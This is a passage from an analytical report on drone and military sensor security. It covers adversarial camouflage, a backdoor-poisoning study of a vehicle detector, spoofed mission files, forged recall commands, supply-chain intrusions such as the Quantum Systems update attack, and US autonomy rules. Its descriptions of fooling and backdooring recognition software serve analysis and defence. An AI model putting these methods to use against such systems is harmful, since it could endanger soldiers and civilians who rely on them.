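Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on two model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The decals failed in all 21 usable comparisons. This doesn't prove that printing made the attack less effective, because even with the 12.1 percent success rate of the corresponding simulation, all 21 attempts would fail about 7 percent of the time.

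Covering the whole vehicle seems to work better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that printed camouflage on a 1:18 scale car had success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three groups of recognition models. The rates were lower than in simulation, which the study attributes mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes.

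These experiments show that printed patterns can mislead recognition software, but not that they would reliably hide a military vehicle. The tests used civilian cars or models. Mud or a camouflage net could cover part of a pattern, and a bright pattern might make a tank easier for a person to spot. An army would have to test the pattern on full-size vehicles, from the heights at which enemy drones fly, and against the drones' recognition software, which it probably could not obtain.

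### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also mislead recognition software by altering the images used to train it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes three aims. Untargeted poisoning makes the software less accurate overall, targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular objects, and a backdoor makes it fail only when a chosen trigger, such as a small printed square, appears in the image. Backdoors are the hardest to find in testing because the software works normally without the trigger.

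In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to put a backdoor into a military vehicle detector. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a coloured square to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to "military truck". The detector was then supposed to report a truck whenever the square appeared in an image.

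The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. With 20 percent of the training images altered, it succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. With 30 percent altered, the highest success rate was 39 percent, and with 40 percent altered it was 52 percent. In that last case, the software's accuracy score on normal images fell from 94 to about 72, a drop that a routine test would probably reveal.

Often, the software mistook normal images for trucks at least as frequently as it did images with the square. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspected that the wrong labels had caused most of the errors and that the software had not really learned the trigger. These results are weak evidence for a practical backdoor, although they noted that stealthier attacks already exist against simpler software that gives each image a single label.

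Liezenga and colleagues also built a defence, AutoDetect, which compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. It tends to reconstruct a strange coloured square badly, so a large error in one part of an image suggests poisoning. Given one poisoned and one clean military image, AutoDetect ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. But it was little better than guessing when the square was 15 pixels wide or less in an image 320 pixels wide. They ran all these tests of the attack and the defence on digitally altered images, so they have no results for a printed square on a real vehicle.

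### Checking what a camera sees against how it moves

A force can also compare the camera's label with evidence that is harder to fake. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested this as a way to protect ports from uncrewed attack boats. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used fishing boats in such attacks, and attackers have put dummies aboard to make boats look crewed.

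Reifschneider first tried printed patterns on images of attack boats. The patterns hid the boat from the camera software in up to 29 percent of attempts, but none of 420 attempts made the software label it as a harmless type of boat. A boat that appears on radar but not on camera is suspicious in itself. An attack boat disguised as a fishing boat is a harder problem, because the camera and the radar both detect it and the camera software labels it as harmless.

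The proposed check tests whether a boat of that type would normally move in that way. Reifschneider used a week of position reports from vessels off the United States as a substitute for radar data. For pleasure boats, the check raises an alarm if the speed exceeds 21.9 knots (41 km/h) or if the boat gets closer to the protected site at more than 10.9 knots. To simulate an attack, Reifschneider replaced the last part of a harmless boat's recorded approach with a run towards the site.

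The second limit caught 94 to 95 percent of boats that looked like pleasure craft and headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles (7.4 km), compared with about 12 percent for the speed limit alone. Knowing the protected site's location improves detection because a pleasure boat may often travel at 20 knots but seldom heads straight for a naval berth.

An attacker who knows the limits can approach at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, the two limits together caught only 27 percent of boats. This route takes longer, which gives guards more time to look at the boat. If the boat turned straight towards the site for the last nautical mile, the check caught 92 percent, but the median warning time was half a minute.

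The check raised a false alarm for 4.9 percent of all harmless approaches and for 12.3 percent of those by pleasure boats. If 200 pleasure boats approached a port each day, the check would raise about 25 false alarms a day. Guards might learn to ignore them, as the crew in GAO's report ignored an intrusion alarm that was always red.

Nobody has tested this check against real attack boats, so how much worse it would perform outside simulation is unknown. Real radar produces false and broken tracks, and in a crowded harbour the system might match the camera's label to the wrong boat.

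### Whether more sensors make deception harder

Kott and colleagues argued that a large and varied network should be hard to deceive because "lying consistently is difficult". An enemy who wants to fake a howitzer for a camera, an infrared sensor and a microphone has to produce the right shape, heat and sound in the same place at the same time.

The argument is sound if the sensors fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of three sensors. If those chances are independent, the enemy has a 2.8 percent chance of fooling at least two. But suppose half of each sensor's 10 percent comes from a flaw in software that all three share, so that they all fail together 5 percent of the time. The chance of fooling at least two then rises to 5.8 percent, and adding more sensors with the same software could not bring it below 5 percent.

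Five drones with the same camera and recognition software are therefore closer to one independent source than to five. A pattern that hides a vehicle from one drone will probably hide it from the others, in which case the median of their reports will be wrong. Drones from five different suppliers may have the same weakness if the suppliers trained their software on the same poisoned images.

Reifschneider's experiment with hull patterns gives some evidence that varied software helps. Patterns designed on one program hid the boat in 18 to 29 percent of attempts against another program from the same family, but in only 5 to 8 percent against a program with a different design. Each rate is based on fewer than 40 images, though the difference is in the expected direction. All the programs were trained on the same images, so a different design seems to have helped even without different training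 data.

Combining different kinds of sensor does not always protect a system against false data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems for cars that combine camera and radar data. They simulated attacks on one sensor at a time. Interfering with the camera images severely reduced the systems' performance, even though the radar data were still correct, because the systems had learned to depend mainly on the camera. Interfering with the radar data had less effect.

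A single object can also fool several kinds of sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes 3D-printed objects that simultaneously deceived a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In a later study it covers, one object was used against camera, lidar and radar at once. All three sensors depend partly on an object's shape, so a metal decoy shaped like a howitzer might deceive them all. A microphone that detects gunfire would add more independent evidence than a fourth sensor that responds to shape.

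Before treating sensors as independent evidence, a force would need to know which software, suppliers and training images they share. It would also need to show operators when the sensors' results conflict. If the camera software identifies a howitzer but the infrared sensor detects no heat, a single combined score of 70 percent hides that conflict, which is the best clue that the gun is a wooden decoy.

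## Whether autonomy makes a drone harder to attack

Jamming and forged commands both reach a drone through its radio, so one possible defence is to build drones that hardly need a radio. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, calls the "tether" to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. By this reasoning, an autonomous drone is harder to attack because it needs its datalink less. This assumes that the software and files that replace the link are harder to attack than the link was.

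The datalink is clearly a weak point for jamming. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. For new pilots the rate could be as low as 10 percent. The official named jamming as the main problem, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The datalink may not be the weakest point for intrusion. An enemy can also get in through a drone's maintenance port, its spare parts or the crew's planning laptop, and autonomy does not close any of these routes.

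### Navigating and aiming without a link

If jamming blocks both the datalink and satellite navigation, a drone can still use its inertial sensors, but their drift grows with time. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

½ × *a* × *t*²

after time *t*. Suppose the error is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After one minute, the drone's estimate of its position is 18 metres off. After 12 minutes, the time it takes to fly 20 km at 100 km/h, the estimate is 2.6 km off. Errors in measured rotation make this worse, because the software then counts part of the pull of gravity as forward acceleration.

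Image matching can correct the drift. Before take-off, the crew loads satellite imagery of the route. In flight, a camera films the ground, and software searches the stored imagery near the drone's estimated position for the best match. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, the software compares features such as roads, rivers and the contours of the land (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). Each good match corrects the estimated position, and a series of matches also reveals errors in the estimated speed. With a match every minute, the drift in the example would stay at about 18 metres.

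The software needs images of distinctive ground to match with its stored imagery. Fog, fresh snow or open water may make a match impossible, and shelling can change a village too much for the software to match it. An enemy could use smoke to hide the ground, but hiding a whole route would take far more effort than jamming a radio.

For the last part of the flight, many drones use terminal guidance, in which software steers towards a target the pilot has marked. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, describes this phase as the final several hundred metres. The software stores the target's appearance and finds it in each new video frame. It has to keep updating the stored image because the target looks larger as the drone approaches.

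A force can also make the signal harder to jam. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026, and that researchers attribute the improvement to modernised satellite navigation equipment.

### How much these drones still need the link

If terminal guidance takes over for the last 500 metres of a 20 km flight, it replaces the pilot for less than 3 percent of the distance, or 18 seconds at 100 km/h. But the pilot is often most likely to lose the link during those seconds. Jammers now protect ordinary vehicles and trenches as well as the most valuable equipment, so jamming is often strongest near the target. A drone may also lose its line of sight to the crew as it descends to attack.

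Before then, the crew usually needs the link to find and choose the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance and generally some communication. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, also concluded that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

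CSIS found that nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission on its own, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U came closest. But CSIS later states in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The drones now in wide use need their link to an operator for less of the flight, but most still need it for choosing what to attack.

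### Hit rates reported from Ukraine

An earlier CSIS study found that AI guidance raised Ukrainian drones' chances of hitting a target "three- or four-fold", according to Breaking Defense (2025). Only crews with low hit rates could improve that much, since a unit that already hits half its targets can at most double its rate. The official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 predicted a hit rate of around 80 percent with AI, which would be eight times the rate of the weakest new pilots but only 1.6 times that of units hitting half their targets. The software may therefore help beginners most, which would fit Andreasen's finding that many experienced pilots still do better by hand.

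Pilots' accounts of AI targeting differ. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who uses the name Mex described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech". He said it worked badly on moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground.

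Even so, Ukrainian units began using terminal guidance software on a large scale, on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones for deeper strikes in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that strikes beyond 20 km had quadrupled between February and April 2026, though the increase may reflect a larger supply of drones rather than the software. The American-designed Hornet, one of the drones used for such strikes, can apparently fly itself over Russian-held territory. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* notes that it is very difficult to know exactly what the AI does.

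The numbers for air defence are smaller. Ukrainian interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted.

Nobody appears to have published a fair test of autonomy, in which the same crews would attack similar targets with the software switched on and off. Even a high hit rate would show only that the drones get through jamming, not whether an intruder could alter their software.

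### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone resists jamming without autonomy. As it flies, it unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light, so an enemy has no radio link to jam or intercept. An enemy would have to reach the cable, the drone or the control station to forge a command. The pilot can see the target clearly until impact and turn the drone away at the last second.

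Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Trench Art argues that AI guidance has largely solved the problem of jamming. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its growing use of cables suggests that software has not solved the problem for its crews.

The cable's weight and its tendency to snag limit how far and how freely the drone can fly. The cable also stays on the ground after the attack, and enemy soldiers may be able to follow it towards the crew. A drone bound for a refinery hundreds of kilometres away cannot use one. Fibre doesn't reduce the number of people needed either. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical FPV strike, including a pilot for each drone, and only autonomy could lower that number much.

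| Type of control | Effect of strong jamming near the target | Can the crew stop the attack in the last seconds? | Other main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio throughout | Crew may lose the drone | Only if the link works | Forged commands |
| Radio, then terminal guidance | Software can finish the attack | Only if the link works | Moving targets |
| Fibre-optic cable | None on control | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Weight, range and snagging |
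| No link after launch | None on control | No | Errors in software and stored files |

### What an enemy can attack instead

An autonomous drone carries software and stored models that a remotely controlled one doesn't need. If it comes down intact, the enemy may be able to copy its recognition software and use the copy to design patterns that mislead the software. Woo and Lee assumed in their experiments that the attacker had this kind of access.

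The drone still gets its mission files from a ground control station. Suppose an intruder there changes the coordinates attached to the stored satellite imagery, by a few metres near the launch point and by 500 metres near the target. The camera works properly and its pictures match the stored imagery. The inertial sensors do not reveal the change because it is smaller than their drift. The drone arrives 500 metres from where the crew sent it. This has the same effect as slowly spoofing its satellite navigation, but without a transmitter that Ukrainian or Russian troops could locate. Signing the files would not help if the intruder changed them before they were signed.

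When different drones share software, a single flaw could affect a whole fleet, as could an improvement. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian companies are developing stand-alone software for recognition, navigation and the final approach that works on many kinds of drone.

For example, suppose a commander sends 100 drones and needs 30 hits. Piloted drones hit 40 percent of the time. Autonomous drones hit 70 percent of the time unless the enemy has found a flaw that stops them all, which has a 10 percent chance. The autonomous drones would average 63 hits and the piloted ones 40. But if each piloted drone hits or misses independently, the piloted attack falls short of 30 hits less than 2 percent of the time, while the autonomous attack falls short 10 percent of the time. The real difference would probably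 be smaller, because one powerful jammer can stop many piloted drones at once.

### A recall command that an enemy could forge

Suppose a drone is two minutes from hitting an ammunition lorry when the drone's crew learns that a bus full of evacuees has stopped beside the lorry. A recall command would save the evacuees, but an enemy who could forge that command could use it to stop strikes when no civilians were nearby.

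Message signing would make forgery very hard, but an enemy could use the key from one captured drone to recall every drone that shares it. A one-time code avoids this. The crew chooses a long random number as each drone's code and puts it through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The drone stores only the result. When it receives a number by radio, it repeats the calculation and turns back if the results match. An enemy who opens the drone finds only the stored result, which does not reveal the code for that drone or any other. Designers can also make the drone accept only an order to abandon the attack. An enemy with a stolen code could then waste a flight but not send the drone to a new target.

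Codes do not help if the enemy jams the recall, so the designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do when it receives nothing. If it continues, it could kill the evacuees. If it turns back whenever it stops receiving regular permission to proceed, jamming stops it as effectively as a forged recall would, and the drone is no harder to stop than before.

Let *q* be the chance that civilians appear after launch and *j* the chance that the enemy jams the link. Let *H* be the harm from attacking when civilians are present and *V* the value of a successful strike. On average, continuing without contact costs *q* × *j* × *H*, and turning back costs (1 − *q*) × *j* × *V*. Turning back is therefore better if

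*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *V*.

The chance of jamming does not affect this comparison. If civilians appear on one flight in 50, turning back is better only if the harm counts for more than 49 times the value of the strike. The right rule would therefore differ between a warship far out at sea and a lorry in a town. But a commander cannot rely on this calculation alone, because the law of war requires whoever controls an attack to call it off on learning that it would do excessive harm to civilians.

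The enemy would also adapt to the rule. If drones turn back when they lose contact, jamming becomes more useful and the enemy will do more of it. If they continue, an enemy might jam a recall order precisely because civilians are in danger. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a similar concern in a letter to the defence secretary, warning that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents that lead allied countries to restrict American bases or overflights.

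A drone can also store a boundary and a time limit, and end its attack if it passes either. This needs no radio link, but the boundary only works if the drone calculates its position correctly. If false satellite signals divert a drone into Latvia, it may calculate that it is still over Russia.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on these questions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and supply-chain infiltration.

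The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack appropriate to the harm unauthorised interference could cause. Testers must run repeated cyber tests and check how the weapon performs against realistic enemy countermeasures. Once the weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link could comply by ending the attack itself, so the directive does not require a permanent datalink. But the directive also adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A crew could not do that to a drone that does not accept radio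 commands.

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A drone that homes in on a target that an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from this review, an exemption that would cover most Ukrainian-style terminal guidance. The directive does not apply at all to manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably excludes fibre-optic attack drones that a pilot flies until impact. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019, under the original version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

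The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026 and annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September. It pointed out that recognition software benefits from retraining on recent battlefield data, but that testing one version can take longer than developing the next.

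### Keeping the link or doing without it

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A drone that accepted no radio commands between launch and impact would have difficulty meeting these requirements. It is less clear whether a drone with a link that the enemy could jam would meet them.

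CSIS argues for drones that can take a goal and work out the route, target and method of attack themselves. It wants American forces to start experimenting in exercises now because Russia is already learning from combat. However, it would also extend Directive 3000.09 to the command software that selects targets and directs drones.

The presidential memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It also requires the government to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade them. A recall command makes a drone more controllable, but it also gives an enemy who steals the code a way to disable it.

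A force would still depend on its network if its drones flew without pilots. CSIS also wants shared software that coordinates thousands of drones and handles millions of data feeds at once. The drones would need links to that software to receive tasks and report what they find. An intruder in the software might misdirect more drones than any single jammer could stop.

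## Suppliers, software updates and outside services

An enemy can use a supply chain attack to get malware into a drone's software without going near the unit that flies it. The attacker first compromises a supplier, component or update that the target trusts. Paulus (2025), in *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces*, a study for the German research institute SWP, explains that the risk begins at a software maker or service provider and the harm appears further down the supply chain, often at the end user.

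Most of a ground control station's defences are designed to stop outsiders. A firewall blocks connections that the station did not request, and login checks stop people without an account. A malicious software update gets past both, because the station requests it and the installer runs with the administrator's rights it needs to replace parts of the program. Crews are also supposed to install updates promptly, since updates fix vulnerabilities. One malicious update can reach every customer within days, whereas an intruder with a stolen password usually has to break into one unit at a time.

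### From the developer to the drone

A developer writes new code and combines it with components that other people wrote. A computer called a build system translates this source code into the finished update. The manufacturer signs the file and places it on an update server, from which ground control stations download it. A station may then install new flight software on the drone.

Signing an update uses two keys, unlike signing MAVLink messages, where the drone and the station share one secret key. The manufacturer keeps a private key and gives every customer the matching public key. Its software reduces the update to a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the file changes, and signs the fingerprint with the private key. The station recalculates the fingerprint and uses the public key to check the signature against it. An enemy who captures the station finds only the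 public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

| Step | What an intruder there could do | Check that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Add harmful code, directly or through a borrowed component | Review of every change by a second person |
| Build system | Insert code that is absent from the source | Comparison with the output of a separate build system |
| Signing key | Sign any file as the manufacturer | Storage in a device that never releases the key, and approval by two people |
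| Update server | Replace an update or hold back new ones | Rejection by the customer of unsigned or outdated files |
| Ground control station | Alter flight software or mission files | Trial on a few stations, and comparison of installed files with the manufacturer's fingerprints |
| Drone | Run altered flight software | The drone's own signature check before installation and at each start |

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since somebody signed it with the manufacturer's key. It does not rule out tampering before the file was signed, or prove that the file is current. An intruder on the update server could offer an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw, so the station must also check the version number.

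Russian spies exploited this limit in 2019–20 through SolarWinds, an American company whose software monitors computer networks. They got their code into its build system, so SolarWinds signed the malicious update itself, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The spies then went further into far fewer networks. Paulus uses the case because one victim was the heavily protected agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The US Energy Department said at the time that the malware had reached only business networks, so the attack is better evidence of how widely a malicious update can spread than of danger to the weapons.

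A trial on a few stations can catch a malicious update that carries a valid signature, but it delays the update for the rest of the fleet. If one update in 1,000 is malicious and a week's trial would expose it half the time, waiting protects the rest of the fleet once in 2,000 updates. When an update fixes a vulnerability, waiting does more harm than good if the chance that an enemy will exploit it during that week is higher than one in 2,000, assuming both attacks would do equal damage. A force could reasonably delay an update that only adds features and install an urgent fix immediately.

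### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a company based near Munich, makes reconnaissance and interceptor drones. It has supplied Ukraine for years, and its other military customers include Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Crews use its QBase software to plan missions, supervise flights and process the data the drones collect. The German armed forces (Bundeswehr) use QBase to control the company's Vector reconnaissance drone, which the troops call Falke.

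Quantum Systems, which makes drones for Ukraine, detected a cyberattack in late October 2026 and announced it on the evening of 12 November. In a statement quoted in InternetUA's *Виробник дронів для України Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки* (2026), the company blamed "hostile" actors and credited its security teams and the authorities with containing the threat. It said that operating its drones posed no risk to users, but did not explain how the intruders had got in or what their malware did.

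The next day Quantum Systems told Reuters that the Bundeswehr's drones were flying again. A spokesman for the public prosecutor's office in Bamberg confirmed a criminal investigation against unknown suspects, which its cybercrime unit is conducting with the Bavarian state police, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026).

The rest comes from press reports. The Financial Times and Der Spiegel reported that the intruders placed a malicious file on the server that distributes QBase updates. Коммерсантъ's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) relays both reports and adds that the file looked like an official update and reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers before a check exposed it. In *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, an article for a Russian security news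 site, Antipov (2026) says the unusual way the update arrived aroused suspicion.

The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution. According to the Financial Times, it was the only customer to do so, and the grounding kept the manufacturer out of recent military exercises. The German defence ministry declined to comment. German media also reported that military counter-intelligence, the domestic intelligence service and the federal cybersecurity agency had joined the investigation.

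Nobody has publicly confirmed that malware reached a drone. The number of customers who installed the file is also unknown, as is whether the intruders gained lasting access to any customer's network. No official had publicly attributed the attack to Russia when the prosecutors confirmed their investigation, although Russia has an obvious motive, since Chancellor Friedrich Merz had announced in early October that Quantum Systems would build thousands of interceptor drones in Ukraine.

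The most important missing detail is whether the malicious file had a valid signature. If it did not, the customers' software should have rejected it automatically, and the remedy is to make sure that it does. If it did, the intruders had reached the signing key or the build system, and every recent QBase update would need to be examined. Antipov found that by 15 November the company had not published the file's fingerprint or any other technical sign that outsiders could use to recognise it. The company may have given these to its customers privately.

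*Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) is a more accurate description of the attack than saying that it failed. If the press reports are right, the malware got through the manufacturer's defences and onto its customers' servers. The attack seems to have failed only at the last steps before the drones, but there is too little public information to be sure of that.

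### Whether the grounding helped the attacker

The attack led the Bundeswehr to ground its drones for a time, although no drone is known to have carried malware. A similar grounding in wartime would leave artillery units without some of their reconnaissance. An enemy might even plant a file meant to be found, because suspicion alone could keep the aircraft on the ground.

Grounding the drones was still sensible in peacetime. An infected control station could have revealed where crews launch from or passed malware to other military computers, while the known harm from grounding them was a missed exercise. Suppose an infected network would harm a force as much as 60 days without its drones, and the chance of infection is one in ten. The expected harm is then equal to six days without drones, so a grounding that removes the risk is worthwhile for up to six days.

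The attacker's gain therefore depends on how quickly the force can show that its stations are clean. A unit might clear them within a day if it knows which version of QBase runs on each computer and has the manufacturer's fingerprints for comparison. Otherwise it has to wait for investigators. The Bundeswehr's grounding ended at most about three weeks after the company detected the attack, but neither the Bundeswehr nor the company has published the date the grounding began.

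Ukraine apparently kept flying the drones. Its forces may have had evidence that their stations were safe, or they may have judged that they could not fight without the drones. The two explanations imply very different things about how well Ukraine checks its updates, and the public evidence doesn't favour either.

### Why military software is exposed

Paulus based the SWP study on more than 65 interviews and a workshop. The study describes four kinds of software supply chain risk. An outsider may attack a supplier, as happened at SolarWinds. An insider may deliberately add harmful code. A supplier may make an honest mistake, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers in July 2024. A supplier may also stop maintaining its software.

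As an example of lost maintenance, she writes that Ukraine's American-made fighter jets were at risk of becoming inoperable in March 2025 without US software updates. This may overstate the risk, because press reports at the time were mainly about updates for the jets' radar jammers. Without those updates, the jets could still have flown but would have become easier to shoot down as Russian radars changed.

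Every component has suppliers of its own. A vendor can write a component, buy it, or download it from a public collection of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use. Vendors usually have no contract with the developers of the components they download and may not know who they are. Paulus found that armed forces often lack a complete list of the software they use, let alone of everyone who contributed to it. The problem grows when a network such as the US Army's NGC2 includes applications from many companies.

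Attackers can also reach a military supplier through its service providers. Between 2013 and 2018, people associated with Chinese intelligence reached the systems of the largest US military shipbuilder through its cloud provider, according to Paulus. The shipbuilder has said it is confident that it lost no data.

Small companies and small open-source projects are often poorly protected, and Ukraine buys its drones from hundreds of manufacturers. Since February 2026, the group GhostShell has targeted the Ukrainian drone supply chain with phishing, in which an attacker impersonates a trusted sender to trick people into opening a file or revealing a password. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) reports that the group poses as a maker of interceptor drones and mainly targets defence and procurement organisations. The article does not report how many recipients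 the group deceived.

The disguise suits its targets because procurement officers hear from unfamiliar drone companies every week and have to open their brochures and price lists to do their job. A rule against opening files from strangers would stop them from buying drones. Procurement offices could instead open such files on a computer with no access to their main network, and confirm any change in a supplier's details by telephone.

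### SWP's recommendations

Paulus advises the German government to first decide how much protection each use of software needs. The armed forces can accept more risk in a program that orders food for a barracks than in one that controls reconnaissance drones, and strict rules for both would waste money and delay useful software. Procurement and IT staff now usually make these decisions case by case. Experts from industry and the defence ministry proposed improvements in 2021, but Paulus found that political and military leaders had not acted on them.

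The Bundeswehr should make one office responsible for supply chain risk. The office's guidelines would require IT staff to check regularly whether each product still receives updates, testers to look for flaws in the Bundeswehr's own systems, and buyers to exclude untrustworthy suppliers. The government should also put security requirements into contracts and procurement rules, and change product liability law to give suppliers a reason to meet them.

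The Quantum Systems attack a year later is a rough test of this advice. Excluding untrustworthy suppliers would not have helped, because the company was itself a victim. Nor would checking that QBase still received updates, because the malicious file was supposedly one of them. Contract terms on how a supplier protects its update server are more relevant, and a single responsible office might have decided sooner which drones could fly.

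The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to meet security standards from December 2027, but it exempts products made exclusively for defence. Armed forces buying a military drone therefore cannot rely on ordinary product law and have to put the security requirements in the contract.

### What a component list can show

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. Paulus wants suppliers to provide six things, including this kind of information. In 2024, the US Army decided to require such lists in most new software contracts.

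A list of software components can help an army find a compromised component, but only after someone has discovered the problem. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a free tool for compressing files, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. Until then, a component list would have shown only an up-to-date version of a respected tool. Afterwards, an army with lists for all its software could have searched them for the two bad versions in minutes, instead of having to ask each supplier or examine each machine.

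A search like this can also produce too many alarms. A drone's software may include a component with a known flaw but never use the faulty part. Paulus therefore wants suppliers to provide exploitability information as well, stating whether an attacker could use the flaw in that product. The buyer has to trust the supplier's judgement or pay someone to check it.

A supplier's list of software components describes what the supplier believes it put into the product. The list stays the same if an intruder adds code in the build system, and it would reveal a malicious file on an update server only if the customer compared digital fingerprints. An enemy who steals the list can use it to look for equipment with known flaws, so a force has to protect the list too.

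### The Viasat attack

Armed forces also depend on services they don't run. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, modems on the KA-SAT satellite network started to go offline across Europe. Viasat, the American company that owned the network, reported that intruders had entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the part of the network used to manage it, and sent commands to tens of thousands of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, which left the modems unable to connect even though the satellite was undamaged.

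The modems accepted the commands because they came from the network's own management system. Paulus describes the attack as a hijacked software update. Viasat at first mentioned only management commands, but in 2023 a company executive said the intruders had also used a server that delivers software to the modems. In either case, the attackers used a channel that customers had no reason to distrust and could not check.

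Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. The manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and neighbouring countries, though the turbines kept producing power. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems. In May 2022 the European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

The attack probably affected Ukraine's forces less than its fame suggests. Paulus writes that Russian intelligence shut down the Ukrainian military's satellite communications. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. But he later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military had used the satellite link as a backup and that landlines had kept working. The attack was skilful and well timed, but the landlines seem to have prevented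 most of the military harm.

### Ukraine's dependence on Starlink

Ukraine soon came to rely on another American company, SpaceX, which runs Starlink. The first Starlink terminals arrived within days of the invasion, and by 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000. When Russia jammed some terminals in March 2022, SpaceX changed their software within about a day. Dave Tremper, a Pentagon electronic warfare official, said the US government needed to be able to respond as quickly.

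The same central control lets one fault affect every user. On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed its internal software, and nobody has shown that an attack was involved. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front and that some missions had continued without video. Starlink had another, shorter failure that September.

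SpaceX can also decide who has service and where. Reuters reported in July 2025 that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022. According to Reuters's sources, troops lost contact, drones lost their video, and an attempt to surround Russian forces failed. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate. In a better-documented case, also in September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate coverage near Crimea for an attack by naval drones.

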